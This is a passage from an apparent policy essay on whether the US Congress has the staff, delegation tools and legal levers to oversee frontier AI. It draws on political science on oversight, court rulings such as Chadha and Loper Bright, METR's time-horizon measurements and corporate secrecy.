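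Agreement with the president's policy does not explain the tariff vote very well. While Joe Biden was president, Senators Mike Lee and Jerry Moran each introduced a bill to require Congress's approval for new presidential tariffs. Both later voted against ending Trump's tariff emergency. They may have changed their minds about tariffs, but it seems more likely that their view of presidential power depended on who was president.

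### Laws that relied on presidential restraint

Partisan deference also weakens checks that Congress has already put into law. Since the 1970s, Congress has often tried to protect officials from political pressure while leaving the president free to remove them. In 1976, after President Nixon had used the FBI for political purposes, Congress gave the bureau's director a ten-year term. Senator Robert Byrd hoped this would keep the director off the president's political "team". But presidents could still fire the director at any time, and did so in 1993 and 2017.

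Other laws set qualifications for the head of the disaster agency FEMA, limited how long acting officials can serve, and required notice before a president removes an inspector general. These rules differ in strength, and some formally bind the president, but they all depend on presidents not using their remaining powers to get around what Congress intended. Congress expected a president who did so to suffer political damage, and that damage is much smaller when half of Congress will defend whatever the president does.

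Lawmakers didn't go further because they wanted someone to be able to remove officials who did their jobs badly, and some doubted that the Constitution allowed stricter limits. In a few cases, such as the Social Security commissioner in 1994, Congress did require the president to have a good reason for firing an official. That option is less secure now that the Supreme Court, as King notes, has sided with Trump on dismissing the heads of independent agencies without cause.

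After Trump's first term, the House passed a bill to close several of these gaps, including a rule that a president could remove an inspector general only for specified causes. Every Democrat and one Republican supported it. The Senate did not pass it, though Congress later enacted parts of it in other laws.

Congress could face the same problem if it wrote the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. The law could give the center's director a fixed term or require notice to Congress before a reorganization, but either rule would help only if enough members objected when a president ignored it.

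### How low capacity weakens the will to act

According to the incentive view, thin staffing is a result of members' priorities, but it can also shape those priorities. Members will want to contest an agency's claim only if someone has pointed out that it is doubtful. On a technical subject like AI, members without good staff will see fewer reasons to object.

Crosson and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which members who arrive in a Congress where leaders write the laws never learn to legislate, so they see less reason to hire people who can. One House aide recalled a committee staffer who had to teach a subcommittee's legislative assistants how a markup works, because none of them had ever staffed one. A markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill, is one of the few places where an ordinary member can still change the text.

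Poor information can also create partisan conflict. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, give the example of a 2015 Senate bill against human trafficking that contained a limit on abortion funding, which Democrats did not notice for two months. The committee had held a hearing, but the witnesses all supported the bill and none went through it in much detail. When Democrats found the clause, the Senate spent weeks fighting over it before passing the bill 99–0.

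Lewallen and colleagues also classified 21,830 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 by whether they examined a problem, an existing program or a proposed solution. Hearings on proposed solutions became less common in twelve of nineteen policy areas. Science and technology had by far the largest drop, about 4 percentage points with each new Congress, though the exact figure is uncertain because the category had only 309 hearings in forty years. If committees seldom examine proposals, members have less chance to find out which ones they would be willing to fight for.

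If will and capacity strengthen each other, hiring experts could help even though members' incentives are poor, provided the experts work on policy. Bigger office budgets would not guarantee that. Crosson and colleagues expect that members would spend much of the money on communications and constituent service, as they did before. They place more hope in members with safe seats, who could rebuild their policy staff without waiting for a party leader's permission. But one of their interviews suggests that this would be hard. A New England Democrat with a safe seat, late in his career, lost one aide in Washington and another in his district. He could afford to replace only one, and chose the district aide.

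## The view that delegation allows oversight without in-house expertise

Since the 1980s, some political scientists have argued that Congress can control experts without employing many of its own. It can give a technical question to an agency that already has specialists, then arrange for others to watch the agency. If this works, House members who hire caseworkers instead of policy aides give up less than they seem to, because caseworkers hear the complaints through which Congress learns that an agency has gone wrong.

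*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long dispute over whether legislators can control the officials they delegate to. Some scholars assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating is abdicating. Others see how much oversight Congress carries out and assume that it is enough. Neither assumption is likely to hold for every agency, so it makes more sense to ask when a legislature can delegate and stay in control.

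### Watching an agency through other people

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that Congress seemed to neglect oversight because critics had looked only for "police patrols", in which a committee routinely inspects an agency. Such a committee spends most of its time on decisions nobody minds, and misses many bad ones because it can examine only a sample. "Fire alarms" rely on complaints from people the agency has harmed, who already know about the problem and have a reason to report it. Members also get credit from a constituent whose complaint they resolve, but none for correcting a violation that bothered nobody. Members who want to be re-elected therefore prefer fire alarms, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress usually got better oversight as a result.

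Congress has to set up fire alarms by law, for example by giving people the right to see an agency's records, comment on its plans or sue it. A complaint usually comes with an explanation of what went wrong, often written by a trade association's lawyers, so a member can act on it with much less expertise than a full inspection would require. The member still has to decide whom to believe, because the agency will have its own explanation. Hall and Miler (2008) add that individual legislators still need to step in even when these legal procedures exist, and that researchers know far less about how legislators decide to do so than about the procedures.

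In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast extended the argument to the steps an agency must take before it makes a decision. They proposed that much of administrative law exists to help "elected politicians retain control of policymaking", as quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a page of graduate students' notes.

Most federal agencies follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when they write a rule. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone who sends them, and explains its final choice. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down. Publication gives Congress time to object before the rule takes effect. Members can learn from the comments which groups the rule would anger, without anyone in Congress having to study it. Those groups and the courts also do part of the work of enforcement. An agency that expects a lawsuit may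 drop a plan early, in which case Congress has influenced it without visibly acting.

Congress can go further and design procedures that favor the groups it wants a program to serve, which political scientists call deck-stacking. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines the comment process for a reform of Medicare's physician fees. The agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This is one case, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. But a comment process on AI rules could easily have the same problem, since AI companies have the data and lawyers to write the most detailed comments.

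### A simple model of when to delegate

A small model shows how expertise affects the choice between delegating and writing detailed rules. Suppose a legislature wants a policy's outcome to be 0 on some scale. The outcome equals the policy plus a random shock, ω, with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance measures the legislature's uncertainty about what the policy will do. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so a miss of 2 gives a loss of 4 and a miss of 3 gives a loss of 9.

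If the legislature writes the rule itself, it has to choose without knowing ω. Its best choice is a policy of 0. The outcome is then ω, and the expected loss is σ².

If the legislature delegates, the agency sets the policy. The agency knows ω but wants the outcome at a distance d from 0, so it chooses d − ω. The outcome is then exactly d, and the legislature loses d².

The legislature should therefore delegate when d² is smaller than σ². With σ² = 9 and d = 2, it loses 4 by delegating and 9 by deciding for itself, so it delegates. If it hires staff who remove two thirds of the uncertainty, its loss from deciding for itself falls to 3, below the 4 it loses by delegating, so it legislates in detail.

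These staff are worth less than they first appear. They cut the legislature's own loss from 9 to 3, but delegation had already brought the loss down to 4, so they improve the result by only 1. Staff who removed half the uncertainty would not improve it at all, because 4.5 is still worse than 4. How much the staff are worth depends on the agency:

| Agency available | Loss from delegating | Best result without staff | Best result with staff | Gain from staff |
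|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nearly the same thing (d = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Differs somewhat (d = 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Differs a lot (d = 4) | 16 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| No agency | – | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The top row shows the best case for the delegation view, in which a well-informed agency wants nearly what Congress wants and experts inside Congress add little. Those experts add the most when the agency wants something quite different, or when there is no agency.

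The model leaves out a good deal, and some of what it omits matters for AI:

- **The agency may not know enough.** If the agency is uncertain too, the legislature loses d² plus whatever uncertainty the agency has left. With d = 2 and a remaining variance of 6, delegating costs 10, which is worse than the 9 from acting alone.
- **The agency's goal can change with the president.** Suppose d is 0 under a friendly president and 4 under an opponent, and each is equally likely. The average distance is still 2, but the expected loss is 8, twice as much as with a steady agency.
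- **Staff also check agencies.** In the model they only help to write rules. If they could instead pull the agency from d = 2 to d = 1, the loss would fall from 4 to 1, a bigger gain than they produce by helping to legislate in detail.
- **Technology changes.** An agency can revise a rule every year, while a detailed statute may stay in force long after its assumptions have failed. This favors delegation on a subject like AI.
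- **A legislature is many people.** Members disagree about where 0 is, and they may fail to pass any law at all.

### How legislatures delegate in practice

Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) tests predictions like these on American laws, including whether Congress gives the executive less discretion under divided government. Benn's *Unilateral Action Reconsidered* (2024) explains that Epstein and O'Halloran measured the share of a law's provisions that give authority to the executive, and how many of 14 types of procedural constraint the law contains. If 40 of a law's 100 provisions grant authority, its delegation ratio is 0.4. This ratio is crude because a minor grant counts as much as a sweeping one.

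According to Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran*, legislatures delegate more to executive agencies under unified government, and more to independent agencies and commissions under divided government. This fits the model if the president's party is a rough guide to d. A majority gives power to officials who will probably use it as the majority would, and otherwise gives it to bodies further from the president. So Congress seems to choose its delegates with some care, but the finding also fits the incentive view, in which members trust a president of their own party too readily.

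John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) measures discretion by the length of statutes, on the theory that longer laws on the same subject give officials more instructions and less freedom. Huber and Shipan argue that legislatures write detailed laws when they distrust the executive and have the capacity to write them. In their study of American states' Medicaid laws, disagreement with the executive led to longer statutes mainly where the legislature had more capacity, which they measured by legislators' pay.

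This result is a problem for the delegation view. A legislature with little expertise may give an agency broad powers because it trusts the agency, or because it cannot write anything more specific. In the model, a legislature with σ² = 9 would delegate even to an agency at d = 2.9, and lose more than 8. Delegating would be its best available choice, but would leave it with little control.

### *INS v. Chadha* and the loss of the legislative veto

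Congress used to have an easy way to take back a decision it had delegated. Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum write in *The Making of Presidential Administration* that before the 1980s, Congress regularly gave presidents new authority over agencies but often made it temporary or subject to a legislative veto. The veto let Congress see what an official decided before choosing whether to accept the decision, which takes less foresight than writing a detailed law.

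In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not, on its own, cancel the executive branch's suspension of a deportation. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel these suspensions, and in 1975 the House did so for Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, and five other people. The Court reasoned that the House's vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so it was a legislative act that both chambers had to pass and send to the president.

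In dissent, Justice Byron White wrote that nearly 200 statutes contained such vetoes. He argued that without them, Congress would have to choose between hopelessly trying to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance and giving up its lawmaking role to the executive.

The model can illustrate his point. Suppose an agency wants a rule at d = 4 but settles for 2 because it expects a legislative veto of anything more extreme. The legislature loses 4 by delegating, compared with 9 if it decides for itself, so it prefers to delegate. After *Chadha*, a president who likes the rule can veto any attempt to cancel it, so the agency can move to 4. The legislature then loses 16 and would do better to decide for itself. Congress has kept delegating anyway, partly because the committee vetoes that outlived *Chadha* still restrain agencies.

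In 1998, the Court also struck down a similar shortcut for the president. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 had let presidents cancel particular spending items and some tax benefits after signing them into law. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) recount in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* that opponents called the act an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power.

Presidents tightened their control over agencies at about the time Congress lost the veto. In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to get White House approval before issuing significant rules. Congress objected, but Ahmed and colleagues attribute its defeat partly to the Supreme Court and partly to President Clinton, who kept much of Reagan's approach. An agency's goal now depends more on who is president, so delegating is riskier for Congress.

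### What *Loper Bright* requires of Congress

From 1984, under a rule called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently themselves. Congress could pass a vague law and expect the agency's experts to work out what it meant.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule. Herring fishing companies had challenged a regulation that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly require these companies to pay for them. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

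On one reading of the ruling, Congress now has to write more precise laws because agencies can no longer repair vague ones, so it would need more people who understand each law's subject. Noveck takes this view, as did the witnesses who told a House hearing that Congress should hire more staff. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, used AI as an example when the Court heard the case. She said Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject and would know that its law had gaps.

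On the other reading, Congress only has to delegate openly. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that some statutes give an agency discretion, such as by telling it to define a term or to regulate as "appropriate". Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. Writing such a clause requires skill in legal drafting more than expertise in machine learning.

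A law might require developers to test "advanced AI systems" without defining the term. Under *Chevron*, courts would have upheld an agency's reasonable definition. After *Loper Bright*, a judge decides which definition is best. But if the law tells the agency to define the term and update the definition every year, courts should usually uphold the agency's choice.

The second reading is closer to what the Court wrote, though it makes delegation sound easier than it is. Members sometimes leave a law vague because they cannot agree on who should decide, and they would have to settle that to write an explicit clause. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court has also required clear authorization for rules of great economic and political importance, which could well include major rules for frontier AI. Congress would also need to know enough to set sensible limits on the agency's discretion,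 which takes less expertise than writing the technical rules itself but more than leaving the whole subject to the agency.

### Many committees, less influence

Delegation works better when Congress can give the agency consistent instructions afterwards. The 9/11 Commission recommended that one committee in each chamber oversee homeland security. Congress instead left 108 committees and subcommittees with some responsibility for the Department of Homeland Security.

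*Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) tested whether such arrangements weaken Congress. It used a 2007–2008 survey of federal executives who ran programs, which 2,225 people in 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least in part. The executives rated how much influence congressional committees and the White House had over policy in their agency, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw it. Subtracting the committees' rating from the White House's gave a score from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House).

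Executives who reported more committees also reported less congressional influence relative to the president's. Across agencies, a step from "1–2" committees to "3–4" moved the score 0.22 points toward the president, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between no committees and nine or more was like the difference between equal influence and the president having "a good bit" while Congress has only "some". Among executives in the same agency, each step had a smaller effect, between 0.07 and 0.09 points.

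An agency that does many different things might attract more committees and also be harder to control. Clinton and colleagues accounted for that, for the agency's ideology and for its importance to President Bush's agenda, and the relationship remained. They also found little sign that committees had gathered around agencies where White House influence was already growing. But the estimate across agencies is imprecise, with a standard error half its size. All the data are officials' perceptions from one Congress under divided government, and officials may notice a White House instruction more readily than a policy they dropped because a committee would have objected.

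The study does not establish why more committees would mean less influence. Committees may disagree with one another, or each may leave the work to the others. In a smaller test with 30 agencies, the number of committees still predicted weaker influence after Clinton and colleagues accounted for ideological differences between the committees, which suggests coordination problems. Congress has trouble even tracking which committees oversee which agencies. In 1993, a joint committee on congressional reform had to find out partly by surveying agencies' staff.

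The two Commerce Department offices that matter most for frontier AI answer to different committees. The House Science Committee oversees the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking oversee export controls. Hiring more staff would not fix this split, and might make it worse if every committee built its own small AI team.

### What committees can do about executive orders

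Presidents also delegate, since an executive order usually tells agencies to do something. Congress can question and fund those agencies even if it had no part in the order. Benn's dissertation examines 1,421 executive orders issued from 1970 to 2021 and scores each for how much authority it gave agencies and how much freedom they had in using it. Of the orders that scored high on both, 12.2 percent led to at least one hearing, compared with 2.5 percent of those that scored low on both. The pattern generally held under unified and divided government. Most of these hearings dealt with narrow policy questions, so they probably gave members less reason to protect or attack a president than the big investigations do.

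Drug testing of federal employees is the best example of a committee getting its way. President Reagan ordered the tests in 1986, and the government's personnel office wrote the regulations. Members of a House subcommittee thought the regulations were too punitive, and at a hearing in 1987 they questioned the program's legality, its cost and the accuracy of the tests. Later that year, Congress barred spending on the tests until the Department of Health and Human Services issued new guidelines that met specifications in the spending act. The act forced the change, which the hearing alone had not done, and someone had to know enough about drug testing to write the specifications.

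A hearing can achieve very little without a law behind it. In 2015, a Republican-led House subcommittee pressed the Labor Department to exempt seasonal guides on federal land from President Obama's minimum wage for federal contractors, but the department refused. President Trump granted the exemption in 2018.

Benn counts hearings but does not measure how often they change policy. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill 2025) examines whether hearings reduce improper payments, which are payments that agencies should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These totaled $247 billion in fiscal 2022. Members of both parties want fewer of them, and audits estimate the rate each year, so this should be an easy subject for oversight. After an agency's officials testified about the problem, its rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The average rate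 for the programs under audit was 5.9 percent in 2021, up from 4.0 percent in 2005. An alternative statistical method did not show a substantial effect, although its margins of error were large.

Other scholars are more optimistic. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight significantly affects agencies and that researchers too often overlook it. Selin and Moore's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than earlier studies assumed. Much of this work happens in letters, staff reviews and program evaluations, though Ban and Hill found that members' letters rarely mentioned improper payments. Hearings probably do more when an official can fix the problem with one decision than when an agency has to rebuild its accounting systems. Overseeing AI would involve both kinds of problem.

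### Frontier AI and the conditions for delegation

Delegation can provide oversight of frontier AI only if a statute delegates authority to an agency, outsiders can see harm in time to raise an alarm, and the agency has expertise and some independence from the president. The United States currently falls short on each condition.

No federal statute gives an agency general authority to set rules for frontier developers, and their safety commitments to the federal government are voluntary. This case falls in the bottom row of the table, where in-house expertise matters most. Fire alarms are also weaker here, because no agency has a duty to act when an outsider reports that a company broke a commitment.

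Exports of AI chips are an exception, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department real authority over them. But the act exempts the department's export decisions from most court review and from the usual requirements for public comment. Congress had security reasons for these exemptions, since a public proposal could give foreign buyers time to stock up. Even so, Congress has delegated power over a central part of AI policy without the procedures that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought would keep an agency under control.

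Outsiders can see some harms in time, but not others. A person who loses a job to a faulty screening program, or finds a fake video of herself online, may well complain to a member of Congress. A model that could help someone build a weapon has no victims until someone uses it that way, and before then the people most likely to know about the danger work for the developer. Congress could create alarms for such cases by protecting employees who report risks and requiring companies to report serious incidents. To do so, it would need to pass a statute and have some idea of which incidents count as serious.

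Agencies are short of expertise too. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) warns that the government lacks technical talent and that staff cuts under the Trump administration have made the shortage worse. In April 2025, nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, resigned. The report is about how agencies use AI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may be better staffed than most agencies, but the center recruits from the same pool. The Partnership wants agencies to do most of the technical work, but it still thinks Congress needs someone who can follow that work. It says Congress lacks timely information about agencies' AI projects, and recommends that each authorizing and appropriations committee have at least one staffer or fellow with hands-on AI experience.

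Independence may be the hardest condition to meet. The Center answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at any time. Traditionally, a Congress that did not trust the president would have created an independent commission. In Clinton and colleagues' survey, executives at independent commissions rated Congress's relative influence 0.78 points higher than other executives did, a much larger difference than a few extra committees made. But now that the Supreme Court has sided with President Trump on firing commissioners, a new AI commission might be hardly more independent of the president than the Center is.

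## The view that AI is too fast and too closely held for any legislature

Some people doubt that one AI specialist per committee, or even fifty, would be enough. They argue that AI changes faster than any legislature can write law, and that AI companies hold most of the facts a legislature would need. Some members of Congress share this worry. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April 2026. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost, said there that he did not "have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits in time.

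### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Writers usually trace the idea to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and to the essay collection he edited with Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In his own chapter, Marchant writes that technologies such as computing and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower to react.

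He also blames the way legislatures write laws, using smog as an example. In 1990, Congress sorted cities into classes by how far they exceeded the federal ozone limit, and gave each class a deadline. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the limit periodically. When the agency did so in 1997, the classes no longer fit the new limit, and in 2001 the Supreme Court told the agency to find a reasonable way to reconcile the two. Congress could have avoided this without knowing anything about future ozone research, by assuming that the limit it had ordered the agency to update would change.

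In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland adds that delay can do permanent damage. Once other businesses and technologies depend on a design, changing it may be very hard, even if a better one was available at the start.

Marchant suggests remedies such as faster rule-making, mandatory reviews and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures would have to enact most of these, so his account of the problem gives little reason to abandon legislative oversight.

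### Soft law, presidents or a slowdown

People who accept that law lags behind technology disagree about what to do. For AI, Marchant favors "soft law", such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can have force. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only from scientists who follow agreed standards.

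But Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programs for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Marchant also concedes that companies have less reason to follow guidelines that would reduce their profits. And he expects private standards for self-driving cars to work partly because manufacturers want to avoid formal regulation. If AI companies were sure that Congress could never pass a law, they would lose that reason to cooperate.

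Another response is to leave fast-moving problems to the executive. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* that legislatures respond to crises too late and know too little, so presidents and agencies have to act, restrained mainly by politics and public opinion. The book is not about AI, but its argument applies easily to it. However, by Marchant's account agencies have slowed down too, and public opinion can't restrain a president on matters the public never hears about.

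A slowdown in AI development would give legislatures more time. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz fears that AI will soon speed up its own development with disastrous results, but he stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this is not inevitable, because people could stop the AI labs or the labs could choose to stop. Unless every leading company agreed to slow down, a law would have to require it. Such a law might be simpler than a full set of safety rules, but Congress would still have to define which work must stop and find out whether companies had obeyed.

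### How far AI moves during one Congress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A Congress lasts 24 months, enough for about 6.7 doublings. If the trend holds, a bill introduced in the first week of a Congress and signed in the last would take effect when models could handle tasks about 100 times as long as when it was introduced.

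Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference:

| Doubling time | Doublings in one Congress | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.24 months (10% shorter) | 7.4 | 170-fold |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102-fold |
| 3.96 months (10% longer) | 6.1 | 67-fold |
| 7 months (METR's estimate for 2019 to early 2025) | 3.4 | 11-fold |

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

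A hundredfold increase in task length does not mean that AI becomes a hundred times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they are "cleaner" than real work, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work.

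Progress on less tidy work has been slower. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics have questioned the index Naam used to extrapolate, but the index alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

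How fast a law goes out of date depends on which facts it relies on, so even a perfect measure of ability would not show it. A statute requiring special tests for any model with a time horizon above eight hours might cover one model in the year it passed and nearly all of them two years later. A duty to report serious accidents within three days does not rely on any particular level of ability, and could last for decades. The calculation is therefore a good argument against putting technical detail in statutes, but a weaker one against legislating at all.

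METR's tests went out of date quickly. In May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. By November it had added harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours. A law that named the old tests would have needed an amendment within months.

### What the companies know

Secrecy would remain a problem even if AI progress slowed. Shortly before the April roundtable, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. It limited access to selected customers because the model seemed able to break into the systems of banks and government agencies. Many members at the roundtable were worried about Mythos, but the company had decided who could use it and how much to say about it. Outside testers do not fully solve this problem, because METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public and cautions that its list does not include all of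 the most capable ones.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access in the fall of 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material.

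A congressional office can read METR's conclusion but could not check it even with ten more staff. Seeing the evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Congress cannot match what AI companies pay the people who could interpret such evidence, but governments can relax their pay rules. Transformer reports that Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, from the usual civil service pay limits. The institute is part of the executive, so it helps Parliament only as far as ministers allow.

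### Lobbyists and witnesses

Companies readily supply information that Congress lacks. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 357 lobbyists for 535 members, or four for each staff member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

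Lobbyists mostly work in private, but hearings leave a public record of whom committees listen to. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17 percent, and universities and think tanks about 8 percent.

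Ban and colleagues compared what witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in the transcripts of House hearings. Federal officials and researchers used these words most, and private citizens and religious groups used them least. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used roughly 32 more of them than a citizen. The measure is crude because a witness can use analytical words and still be wrong.

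Committees also call different witnesses at different stages. Researchers, officials and corporations appear more often at hearings without a bill, when members are still learning about a subject, while labor unions and trade associations appear more often at hearings on a bill. On a subject as new as AI, companies can therefore shape how members understand the problem before anyone has drafted a bill.

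Party politics also affects which witnesses committees call. Under divided government, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rose by 2 points. Ban and colleagues think committees were limiting the influence of a president from the other party. If so, they did it by hearing from fewer of the best-informed witnesses.

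One result counts against the claim that more staff would make no difference. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had used it most called at least 24 percent fewer outside researchers, relative to other committees, instead of calling more to make up for the loss. Expert staff seem to help committees find outside experts and decide which to trust. But the evidence comes from only two committees, and they lost committee staff at the same time, as other committees did.

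### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. On September 20, 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for authority to buy $700 billion of troubled mortgage assets, with no review by the courts. The House rejected a longer version on September 29, and stock prices plunged. Both chambers had passed a revised bill by October 3. It created an oversight panel and a special inspector general, but members of Congress had little time to examine the plan. Within two weeks the Treasury changed course and began buying shares in banks, which the law's broad wording allowed.

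In March 2020, Congress took about eight days to pass the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth roughly $2 trillion. The Senate approved it 96–0 and the House by voice vote. The act set up a commission to oversee emergency lending, but congressional leaders never agreed on a chair.

Congress, then, can sometimes act fast enough. But in both cases the danger was already obvious, the president wanted a law, and the main remedy was money, which existing agencies could hand out. An AI emergency might offer none of these advantages. A law passed eight days after a model helped someone release a pathogen would be too late to prevent the release. Members could draft an emergency bill in advance, but only if someone knew enough to write it.

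### Triggers, reviews and sunsets

A legislature can also write laws that allow for change. It can set a broad duty, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and leave the details to an agency, provided there is one to take them on.

A trigger is a provision that requires a set response when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer to notify the government and delay release when a model passes a certain test. Congress votes once, in advance, so the response can be immediate. But if the developer runs the test, it can choose a weak version. Triggers also tend to fail when the required response is another act of Congress. Under a 2003 law, if Medicare's trustees warn two years in a row that general taxes will soon cover more than 45 percent of the program's costs, the president must propose a remedy and Congress must consider it quickly. President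 Bush sent a proposal in 2008, but the House voted to suspend the fast procedure.

Mandatory reviews make someone reconsider a law on a schedule, and the right interval depends on the technology. At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. Over five years, the interval at which the Environmental Protection Agency must review its air standards, they would grow about 100,000-fold. But frequent reviews take up staff time, and legislators can skip them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider voting on whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored that duty for decades.

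A sunset clause is harder to ignore because the law expires if nobody acts, but its effect still depends on what members know. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed a surveillance law that included a provision on business records with an expiry date. Congress renewed the provision in 2011, when many members did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the program in 2013. When the provision next expired, in 2015, the program's opponents had the leverage to end bulk collection.

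Sunsets can also end a law that most members want to keep. The federal program for securing high-risk chemical plants, which began with the 2006 spending act, lapsed in July 2023. The House had just voted 409–1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. An AI company that disliked a safety law with a sunset would need only an ally who could delay the renewal, not enough votes for repeal.

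### Forcing companies to disclose

Some of the information gap exists because no federal law requires companies to disclose the missing information. Committees can begin by requesting it in a letter, as a House committee did in 2025 when it asked Nvidia about its chip sales in Asia, and follow with a subpoena. To decide what to demand from Anthropic, a committee could start with METR's report, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But subpoenaed documents show what a company knew on a particular date, and if the company fights the subpoena, the models they describe may no longer be in use by the time the committee receives them.

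A disclosure duty, like those California and the European Union have enacted, can require developers to report test results and serious incidents as they occur, including for models they have not released. It can fail if companies decide for themselves which incidents are serious, or if nobody in government has time to read the reports. Reading them would take a few specialists, a much smaller staff than Congress would need to keep up with the research itself.

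Companies will object that some of this information would help competitors or foreign governments. Congress already handles such secrets through its intelligence committees, whose cleared staff can read material that the public cannot. The risk is that a committee may not share what it learns with other members. Before the 2011 vote, the administration prepared a classified description of the phone-records program for all members of Congress, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on.

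## Does more expertise produce stronger checks on the executive?

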